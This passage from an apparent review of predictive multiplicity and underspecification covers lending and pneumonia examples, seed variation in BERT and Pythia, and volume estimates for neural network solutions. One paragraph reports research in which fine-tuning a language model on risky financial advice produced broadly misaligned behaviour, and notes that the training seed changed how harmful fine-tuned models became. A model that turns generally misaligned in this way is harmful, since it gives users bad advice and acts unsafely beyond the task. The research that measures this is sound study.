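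Voting does not help when the runs are evenly split. The majority then falls on either side by chance, and a borrower who gets 51 of 101 votes looks the same in the records as one who gets all 101. A selective ensemble makes a prediction only if the majority is large enough. The limit can be set so that an evenly split training process would rarely produce such a majority by chance. With 101 models and a 5% significance level, at least 61 have to agree.

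| Share of training runs that approve the borrower | One model approves | Majority of 101 approves | Selective ensemble approves | Selective ensemble makes no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 95% |
| 55% | 55% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 51% | 49% |
| 70% | 70% | Almost 100% | 99% | 1% |

Two selective ensembles trained separately would almost never give the same person opposite predictions. If individual models split evenly on a borrower, one ensemble would approve her and the other refuse her only about once in 1,000 times. However, one ensemble may make a prediction when the other abstains. If 60% of models would approve the borrower, one ensemble would often approve her while the other sends her case to a loan officer.

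Declining to predict addresses the borrower's complaint better than voting does, because an unexplained choice between models no longer decides her case, but someone still has to decide it. With data like the COMPAS records, a court would have to handle a large share of cases some other way, and its judges may be no more consistent than the models. Those cases may also come disproportionately from one group, as in the earlier example.

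Both methods base confidence on agreement between models, which can be a mistake because models can unanimously give the wrong answer, as Lockfisch and colleagues' X-ray networks often did. The developer also has to choose which models vote and how large a majority is enough, and different reasonable choices can still give the same person different results.

Voting is not reliably more accurate than carefully choosing one model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* compared the average of 25 good models with the single model that had scored best on held-back data. The single model was slightly more accurate on three of four data sets, by a relative 0.4% on two and 2.6% on the third, so the main case for voting here is its stability.

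### Reconciling models that disagree

Roth and colleagues (2023) proposed correcting the models instead of combining their predictions by vote. When two models disagree substantially about a large enough group, they cannot both be right about it on average. The researchers' algorithm, Reconcile, finds such a group, compares both models' predictions with the group's actual outcomes, and adjusts the model that is further off.

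Suppose one model gives 200 past borrowers an average default risk of 20%, the other gives them 40%, and 35% defaulted. The first model is off by 15 points and the second by five, so the algorithm adds 15 points to the first model's estimates for this group. It then finds another group on which the models disagree and repeats the correction, until they agree about almost everyone.

The process must end because each correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. Adding the average error $z$ to every estimate in a group lowers the average squared error there by $z^2$. If the models differ by at least $\varepsilon$ in the same direction for everyone in the group, the true rate is at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one model's average. Correcting that model therefore lowers its average squared error in the group by at least $\varepsilon^2/4$. For a gap of 20 points and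 a group that makes up 5% of the data, this is at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 over the whole data set. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so two models that each start at 0.2 need at most 800 corrections in total.

Reconciliation weakens the second premise of the borrower's complaint, because the evidence can favour one model for borrowers like her even when the two models tie overall. This requires data on enough similar borrowers. With 200, the default rate has a standard error of about three points, which is small enough to tell 20% from 40%. The standard error rises to about 15 points with only ten borrowers, which is too large to distinguish those rates reliably. The method therefore has the least evidence for people with unusual features.

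*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* adapts the idea to a whole collection of models and begins with the pairs that disagree most. For each pair, it finds the worse model on the disputed group and shifts its estimates by

$$z^* = \lambda(\bar{y} - \bar{f}) + (1-\lambda)(\bar{c} - \bar{f}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the actual rate in the group, $\bar{f}$ the worse model's average estimate and $\bar{c}$ the average over all the models before any corrections. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the outcomes get compared with the consensus. In the example above, with a consensus of 30% and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5 points. The program keeps a correction only if it lowers the model's squared error on held-back records by a set amount. It then applies the same shift to new people about whom the two models disagree in the same direction.

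The researchers tested reconciliation on COMPAS and three sets of American census data, with 25 models of several kinds for each. They counted two models as disagreeing about a person when the probabilities they predicted differed by more than five percentage points. Reconciliation cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to nearly 100%. Compared with the plain average of the original models, accuracy fell by 0.7% on COMPAS and rose by 0.3% to 2.6% on the census data.

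Reconciliation pulls models together, so much of the drop in disagreement follows directly from the procedure, and the accuracy figures are more informative. A third check compared each person's prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in the held-back data. Reconciliation reduced the average gap by only 1% to 5%, because it cannot detect a bias that all the models share.

To address shared bias, the researchers also adjust each model towards the outcomes of similar people, a method they call local patching. By itself, it reduced that gap by 6% to 14% but lowered accuracy on every data set. They suspect overfitting, since they based each adjustment on only five neighbours. Combining it with reconciliation and a third step, outlier correction, kept most of the reduction in disagreement and lowered accuracy only on COMPAS.

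Outlier correction is harder to defend to the people affected. When the models on average confidently predict one outcome and the training data record the other, it changes the record to match the prediction. This makes sense if the record is wrong. But a borrower who repaid when the models predicted default would be relabelled as a defaulter, and later models would be less likely to learn to recognise people like her.

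The result of reconciliation can also depend on which models are used. Chou and colleagues ran Reconcile on a reference model and a second near-equal model. When they chose the second model because it strongly reversed the decision in a given case, both models ended up with the reversed decision in 31% of COMPAS cases, compared with 7.5% when they chose it at random. Part of the difference arises because many of the randomly chosen models already agreed with the reference model about the case. On the census income data, 71% of cases stayed in dispute when they chose the second model deliberately, compared with 16% when they chose it at random. Reconciliation is therefore more convincing when a neutral party chooses the models or when many models are included.

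A simpler way to make models agree more is to calibrate each one, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* tested this on nine credit data sets. Calibration reduced disagreement when the original probabilities were systematically too high or too low. When they were already about right, it could increase disagreement, because flexible methods fitted noise in the records used for calibration and pushed some applicants across the threshold. A lender should therefore check whether its models need calibrating before relying on calibration to make decisions more consistent.

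### Leaving close cases to chance

Voting and reconciliation both aim to give each person a single prediction. If every lender used them on similar data, the lenders would all tend to refuse the same people, which is the outcome that worries Creel and Hellman. Creel and Hellman therefore favour breaking up the uniformity, and one way to do so is to introduce some randomness.

Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice from an arbitrary one. A random choice is one somebody deliberately leaves to chance, and they quote the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky: "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned". A housing authority with more equally needy families than homes might have a good reason to hold a lottery. The families it turns away can then learn why they did not get a home and that they had the same chance as the others.

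A lender could draw a model from the Rashomon set at random for each applicant. An applicant whom 60% of those models approve would then have a 60% chance of a loan. If ten lenders drew independently, the chance that all ten refuse her would be about one in 10,000. If all ten shared one model, itself picked at random from the set, that chance would be 40%. Random draws change nothing for applicants on whom all the models agree.

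In the experiments with 25 models, drawing one at random for each person was 1% to 4% less accurate, in relative terms, than averaging them. This is expected because a random draw is on average only as accurate as the typical model, while averaging lets some of the models' mistakes cancel out. The lender bears the loss of accuracy, while randomising mainly benefits applicants, so lenders have little incentive to randomise unless a regulator requires it.

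Picking a good model at random also does not help people whom every good model rejects, such as Jain and colleagues' qualified but "risky" patients. A lottery meant to help them has to include people the models rank low. Where there is only one decision-maker, as in a criminal court, it does not help a defendant that another draw might have gone the other way. In such cases, declining to predict is easier to defend than a lottery.

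### How much to disclose

A person can contest an arbitrary decision only if she knows it was arbitrary. The most open policy would be to publish all the near-equal models, so that anyone could check what each would have decided. But *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) finds that this puts the people in the training data at risk. Each model reflects the data slightly differently, so an attacker who sees more models can infer more about the records used to train them. The leak grows with the diversity of the set, but a diverse set is also the most useful to a person who wants to contest a decision.

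The same paper identifies a benefit of keeping many models without publishing them. If an attacker finds inputs that fool the model in use, the developer can switch, without retraining, to another near-equal model that those inputs do not fool. The set also remains valid when the population changes slightly, so the developer does not have to recompute it each time.

A lender could give the borrower what she needs while disclosing far less than the models themselves. It could tell her what share of its good models would have approved her, or her viable prediction range, and send her application to a loan officer if the models conflict. Many such answers together might still leak some information. This approach also works only if the lender has looked for other good models, which a developer who trains only one model has not done.

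## Underspecification: equal test scores, different behaviour on new inputs

A lender that trains several good models and compares them on past applicants can miss differences that appear only with a new kind of applicant. The models may have learned different rules that give the same results on every record the lender holds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls the full procedure of training and checking a model a pipeline. It calls a pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally strong test scores, and the danger is that these models behave differently in use.

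Researchers usually measure predictive multiplicity by counting conflicting predictions on data like the training data. Underspecification is different, because an underspecified pipeline may produce models that agree on all such data.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia from two features. The first, $x_1$, is +1 if the scan shows a shadow on the lung and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $x_2$, is +1 if staff used a portable scanner and −1 if they used the fixed one. Half of the patients have pneumonia. They all have a shadow and are too ill to leave their beds, so staff use the portable scanner. The other patients have no shadow and go to the fixed scanner. The classifier predicts pneumonia when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$.

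Since the two features are equal for every patient, any classifier with $w_1 + w_2 > 0$ classifies every patient correctly. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this condition, and they all make the same predictions. Ambiguity and discrepancy are therefore zero, however many more patients the hospital tests.

A second hospital uses portable scanners for every patient. For a patient without a shadow, the score is $w_2 - w_1$, so a classifier predicts pneumonia only if the scanner has the larger weight. If 10% of the patients have pneumonia, the classifiers that rely more on the shadow are right about everyone. The others predict pneumonia for everyone, so they are right about only 10% of patients and disagree with the first group on the remaining 90%.

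Training does not favour either of them. Logistic regression changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value. The features are equal in every training case, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.03 and −0.01 and training adds 5 to each, a sick patient at the first hospital scores 10.02. A healthy patient at the second scores −0.04, so the model predicts no pneumonia. With a seed that swapped the two starting weights, it would predict pneumonia for the same healthy patient.

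In this case the predicted probability, 51%, at least gives a warning. With starting weights of 3 and −1 it would be 98%.

This can also happen in real networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks can learn to classify sequences of brackets by checking either that the brackets nest properly or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules give different answers on sequences such as "())(", which appear only in a separate test. Networks that learned the nesting rule score 100% on that test, and those that learned the counting rule score 0%.

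### D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in systems similar to those that companies and hospitals use. For each system, they built a "stress test" for a property that matters in use but that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. They ran the test on versions of the system that had nearly the same ordinary test scores and usually differed only in their random starting weights.

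In an image-recognition experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the standard network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Random selection of the 50,000 test photographs would account for less than 0.2 points, so the copies really did differ on the pixelated versions.

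The medical experiments followed the same plan:

- **Eye disease.** The networks graded diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.
- **Skin lesions.** The networks identified skin conditions, and the stress test scored them separately for each skin type. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Part of this is to be expected, because each group has fewer test images than the whole.
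- **Health records.** The networks predicted acute kidney injury. Hospital records reflect doctors' habits, such as when they order blood tests, as well as the patient's condition. The copies reacted differently when the researchers changed the time of day or the tests ordered.

D'Amour writes that, across all the systems, the copies' scores varied substantially more on stress tests than on ordinary tests, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Results on different stress tests were only weakly correlated, so a copy that did well on one kind of damaged photograph might do badly on another. Averaging the copies often helped, but where they varied a lot, the average could do worse on a stress test than the best single copy.

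### A hundred runs of one language model

The clearest early example in language comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

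All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 questions. Every run was right on 6,526 questions and every run was wrong on 526. On the other 28%, some runs were right and others wrong, so the runs also showed some ordinary predictive multiplicity.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implied by another if it uses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model using this shortcut predicts that it does.

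| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | About 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last three. On the swapped sentences, the lowest-scoring run always accepted the false conclusion, while the highest-scoring run rejected it 66% of the time. The two therefore disagreed on 66% of these sentences, though a typical pair of runs disagreed on only 7% of the standard questions.

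The 100 runs also seem to have found about two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the runs that used sentence structure and those that relied on the words alone in two separate basins of the loss. Basins are regions of low loss separated by weights that fit the data worse.

### Whether larger models vary less

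BERT and ResNet-50 are very small by 2026 standards, and the starting model matters as well as its size. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if researchers also repeated pretraining, BERT's first stage of training, with new seeds.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining with ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had briefly jumped during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On a question with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree 62.5% of the time. These small models could not handle the harder questions,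 so much of the disagreement may be between guesses.

Several newer results suggest that larger models vary less. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the language model Qwen2.5 to random values and retrained it with 80 seeds. One tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion version reached about 25% or more. But the larger version also split when the data contained fewer exam questions, so increasing the size lowered the share of exam questions at which the runs split but did not eliminate the split.

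An ordinary test score would reveal that split, but the same researchers' experiments on addition are closer to underspecification. They trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the accuracies fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew.

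In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points, but far less than the 66-point difference for BERT.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, to give risky financial advice. They varied the schedule for the size of the training steps and found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. The largest gap in behaviour between such runs shrank steadily as they added evaluation questions, which suggests that it was mostly noise.

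A better-behaved solution may still exist. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the generally misaligned solution is much easier to reach than one that is misaligned only on the narrow task. The narrowly misaligned solution may belong to the Rashomon set even though ordinary training rarely reaches it. Changing the schedule may also produce less variation than changing the seed would.

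The seed can still matter in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only sampling noise. Some of the reported differences between recipes were too small to distinguish from this variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), changing only the seed moved the harmfulness score of a model with about a billion parameters between 0.73 and 0.82. Every fine-tuned version was more harmful than the original, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

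Comparisons like these have to allow for noise from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but this would have fallen to an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. The larger model was therefore less stable, and test-set noise explained little of its variation.

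Larger models tend to vary less between seeds in their average scores and in many skills, but a particular behaviour can still depend on the seed. There is little evidence for the largest models because each training run is expensive. If one run in ten produces an unusual behaviour, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will show it.

### Every measure depends on the inputs examined

Two sets of inputs enter any measurement of multiplicity. One set, $P$, decides which models are good enough, and the other, $Q$, is where the analyst looks for disagreement. With both written out, discrepancy becomes

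$$\mathrm{Disc}_{P,Q}(\varepsilon) = \max_{h \in R_P(\varepsilon)} \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[h(x) \neq h_0(x)\big],$$

where $R_P(\varepsilon)$ is the Rashomon set according to the loss on $P$. Most studies use the same kind of data for both.

For the pneumonia classifiers, discrepancy is 0% if $P$ and $Q$ both come from the first hospital. With a baseline that relies on the shadow, it rises to 90% if $P$ comes from the first hospital and $Q$ from the second. If $P$ includes patients from both hospitals, discrepancy falls back to 0% at zero tolerance because the classifiers that rely on the scanner no longer qualify for the Rashomon set. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the Rashomon ratio also falls, from 50% when $P$ covers only the first hospital to 25% when it covers both.

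Accuracy limits disagreement only when $P$ and $Q$ match. On the standard test, two BERT runs could disagree on at most about 33% of questions, the sum of their error rates. That limit does not apply to the swapped sentences, where two runs disagreed on 66%.

Even inputs that do appear in $P$ may be too rare for a model's predictions on them to affect its accuracy much. If the class is flexible enough and the tolerance is one percentage point, an accuracy test does not limit what a model can predict on a group that makes up one input in 1,000.

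Whether models seem to grow more alike during training can depend on which inputs are tested. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models from the PolyPythias collection, using five seeds for each size. Early in training, the models drifted apart while all were improving, and the larger ones then slowly became more similar again. They agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they were further apart at the end of training than before it began. A test that sampled mostly common words would therefore understate how much the seed matters.

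*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the Rashomon set for a whole population of cases from the set researchers can measure on a validation sample. A larger sample brings the measured set closer to the population set. Neither set covers inputs from outside that population, such as the second hospital's patients.

### What remains after a stress test

One could object that this is not a separate problem. If a classifier has to work at the second hospital, the developer should test for that. Models that fail the test are then not as good as the others, so the Rashomon set shrinks. The spread that D'Amour and colleagues found would show only that their ordinary tests left out something the user wanted.

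D'Amour largely agrees. He thinks underspecification can be resolved only by specifying the problem better, through more precise requirements, knowledge of the subject and better-designed data. This works in the pneumonia example, where a few healthy patients from the second hospital are enough to expose every classifier that relies on the scanner.

Using stress tests to choose among training runs works less well when there are many requirements. Results on different stress tests are only weakly correlated, so each test rules out different runs. If half of all runs pass each of five unrelated tests, only about three runs in 100 pass all five. A developer can train enough runs of a small network to find one that passes, but may have only one or two runs of a large language model to choose from.

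Picking the best run does not help when every run fails, as when all 100 BERT runs scored 4% or less on the passive sentences. The developer then has to change the training, for example by adding such sentences to the data, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. A run can also pass at one point in training and fail later. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models whose ordinary accuracy stayed steady during training while, for some seeds, their accuracy on a new kind of sentence kept swinging up and down. Testing one saved version of such a model does not reliably predict how the next will perform.

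The harder problem is that someone has to think of the test first. The first hospital can't tell from its records that the type of scanner matters, because every classifier it could train is right about all of its patients. To write a test that separates the classifiers, it would need to know how other hospitals use their scanners.

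## Counting solutions in neural networks and language models

A developer who cannot anticipate every test might want to know how many kinds of solution training can produce. If nearly every run produces the same kind, what she learns from one model applies to the others, but if there are dozens of kinds, the next run may behave in a way nobody has examined. For small decision trees, programs such as TreeFARMS can answer the question by listing every good model. No program can do this for a network with billions of parameters, and counting every good set of weights would not give the number of kinds of solution.

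### Why counting parameter settings fails

Different weights can give exactly the same function, as when two units in a layer swap places along with their weights. A layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, possible orderings. Many networks also use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Any other positive factor works too, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function.

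Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out the related problem that a network's loss can change when its predictions don't. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying all the weights of one layer by ten multiplies every output by ten. The network still picks the same class for every image, but if it already classifies the training data correctly, its log loss falls towards zero. A Rashomon set defined by log loss can therefore include one network and exclude another that picks the same classes.

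Some functions have far more copies than others, so the copies do not cancel out when functions are compared. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and its output by a weight $b$, and the data do not require the unit at all. Training can turn the unit off by making either weight zero, which leaves the other free to take any value. A function that leaves many units unused therefore fills much more of the parameter space than one that needs them all, which is why researchers who study large networks measure the volume that solutions fill.

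### How volume shrinks around a flat minimum

The ellipsoid formula for volume assumes that the loss rises in every direction from its minimum. An idle unit with weights $a$ and $b$ breaks that assumption. It contributes $ab$ to the output when it should contribute nothing, so with squared error and inputs of ±1 it adds $a^2b^2$ to the loss. This term is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the loss does not rise along either axis.

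Let both weights range from −1 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.0001. For the bowl $a^2+b^2$, the good settings form a disc of radius 0.01, which fills about 0.008% of the square. For $a^2b^2$, the condition is $|ab| \le 0.01$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every $b$ qualifies when $a$ is below 0.01, and otherwise $b$ can go up to $0.01/a$. The good settings fill a share of

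$$0.01 + \int_{0.01}^{1}\frac{0.01}{a}\,da = 0.01\,(1+\ln 100) \approx 5.6\%,$$

and the other three quarters are the same by symmetry. The good settings form a cross about 700 times as large as the disc. Lowering the tolerance to 0.000001 widens the gap, because the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross only by a factor of seven, to 0.8% of the square.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use this rate of shrinking as a measure of a network's complexity. They build on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters can change without changing the function. As the tolerance approaches zero, the volume of good settings near a minimum $w^*$ follows

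$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number. For a bowl with $p$ parameters, $\lambda = p/2$ and $m = 1$, which agrees with the ellipsoid formula. For the cross, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, and the logarithm explains why the cross shrank by a factor of seven instead of ten. When $m = 1$, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore interprets a small coefficient as low effective complexity.

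### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can map the good settings around a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when the weights wander. They start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step combines a push that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, some random noise, and a pull back towards $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

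$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big[\text{average } L(w) - L(w^*)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases.

In the bowl, the weights move less far in directions where the loss rises more steeply. The steeper rise and the shorter distance cancel, so each weight adds the same amount, $\frac{\ln n}{2n}$, to the average loss. With $p$ weights, the formula therefore gives the correct value, $p/2$. A direction in which the loss is completely flat adds nothing. If a network trained on 10,000 cases shows an average rise of 0.05, the estimate is that rise multiplied by $n/\ln n$, which is about 1,086 × 0.05, or 54. The volume around that network shrinks as it would in a bowl with 108 parameters, however many parameters the network has.

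Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear function between them. The true coefficient of these networks is known from theory, and the estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image network, with different settings. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. The true coefficient of such a network is unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks.

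Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) describe an indirect check for larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If many nearby settings do equally well, a developer can round the weights coarsely without doing much harm. They tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, rounding the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

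This is good evidence that the estimates reflect something real about models of that size. It is weaker evidence about different solutions to one problem, because it compares stages of each model's training rather than finished models with the same loss. A rise of 0.5 is also large for a quantity defined as the tolerance approaches zero, although other tolerances gave similar results. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

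### From volume to probability

The coefficient describes the surroundings of one solution and does not count solutions. It does, however, bear on how common a solution would be under an idealised kind of training. Suppose a procedure drew weights at random and accepted them with a probability proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$, which is how a Bayesian statistician would weigh them. It would then end up near $w^*$ with a probability roughly proportional to

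$$e^{-nL(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

If two solutions have equal loss on 10,000 cases and coefficients of 50 and 60, the procedure would find the simpler one 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times as often, leaving constants aside. It would find both equally often if the more complex one's loss were lower by 10 × ln(10,000)/10,000, or 0.009. With a million cases, a difference of 0.00014 would be enough. Volume therefore determines which solution the procedure favors only when their losses differ by much less than the tolerances in most studies of Rashomon sets.

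### The chance of hitting a trained network at random

Solutions with the same exponent can have different volumes, because the constant $c$ can differ between them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself, defined as the probability that weights drawn from the distribution used to initialize training behave like a given trained network. Two networks count as behaving alike if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs is below a small cutoff, usually 0.01.

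Their method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction and searches for the distance $r$ at which the behaviour has changed too much. In $p$ dimensions, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of $r^p$ over all directions. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which $r$ is 10% larger contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴¹) times as much to that average. The few directions with the largest $r$ therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and a random sample almost never includes them. The estimate from sampled directions is right on average, but almost every individual estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

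Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for the oversampling. To find flat directions in a large network, they use the running record of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. They can compare versions of the method by the size of their estimates. Each estimate is right on average and cannot be negative, so it is more than ten times the true value at most one time in ten. Because estimates that are far too high are very unlikely, the largest estimate is usually the most accurate.

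For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This is roughly as if each weight independently had a one in 400 billion chance of landing close enough.

This number could be too small, because the method counts only settings that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows how this misses parts of a region that bends. The method also misses reordered copies of the network elsewhere, but these barely affect the estimate. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, so even 100 such layers would change the exponent by only about 257,000 out of 360 million. A different limitation is that Scherlis and Belrose compared behaviour on just 20 text sequences in the Pythia experiment, so networks inside the region may behave differently on other text.

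*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* defends such estimates by arguing that volumes may differ between solutions by more than the estimation errors. In one experiment that supports this, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network of 3.4 million parameters normally, and trained another to fit the same training data but do badly on other images. The second network had a smaller volume, even when they measured it on training images where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable.

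Finer comparisons are harder because a small relative error in the exponents could reverse the ranking. If two solutions have exponents that differ by only 0.1%, their volumes differ by a factor of about $10^{360{,}000}$, so the larger would take practically all of the probability. Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrank with the cutoff about as fast as in an ordinary bowl, whereas studies using the other volume method, the local learning coefficient, find slower shrinking. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from comparing outputs instead of losses, or from the starting distribution, which limits how far a flat direction can extend.

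### Whether training picks solutions by volume

Volume helps predict what training will produce only if training favours large regions. The best evidence that it does comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of training a network in small steps on small batches of data. Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, each time until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images.

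There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same few tens accounted for 90% of the estimated probability when weights were drawn at random from those that fit the training data. For the most common labellings, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Trained networks made slightly more mistakes on average, 1.88% against 1.61% for the random weights.

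Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it about larger networks. First, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches an infinitely wide network, because drawing random weights would have taken far too long. Second, the number of functions counted depends on the number of test images. Suppose two runs disagree on 2% of images, independently from one image to the next. They would give identical labels to 100 images 13% of the time, but to 1,000 images only about twice in a billion. With a larger test set, nearly every run would therefore count as a new function.

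Peleg and Hein reached a different conclusion, that the solutions training finds are rare among all those that fit the data. They drew weights at random and kept the networks that classified 16 training images correctly. Chiang and colleagues had used this "guess and check" method in 2022 and found that random networks did about as well on new images as trained ones. Peleg and Hein reproduced that result, with accuracies of 82.8% for random networks and 83.6% for trained ones. But the trained networks had started from unusually large weights, which made the loss tiny as soon as every training image was classified correctly, so training practically stopped there. Networks trained from standard starting weights reached 96.3%.

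The amount of data may explain much of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. Guess and check would take too long with hundreds of images, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a score for each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its score, which makes further visits less likely. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the scores show how many networks have each combination.

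With 30 training images, gradient descent beat the typical random solution by 21 to 30 percentage points, depending on the network and the images. With 600 images, it led by 5 to 14 points. The lead generally shrank as images were added, but in one case it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues, who used larger data sets and often found that the typical solution did at least as well as a trained one. If the trend continues, we would expect the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images.

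Two ways of choosing a solution can match in test accuracy but produce networks that behave differently. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that could do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some came from ordinary training and others from sampling by volume. When both kinds then had to memorise noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. So a forecast based on volume might correctly predict the next training run's accuracy but be wrong about how the resulting network behaves. All of these experiments used networks that are tiny compared with current language models.

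### Disagreement between fine-tuned language models

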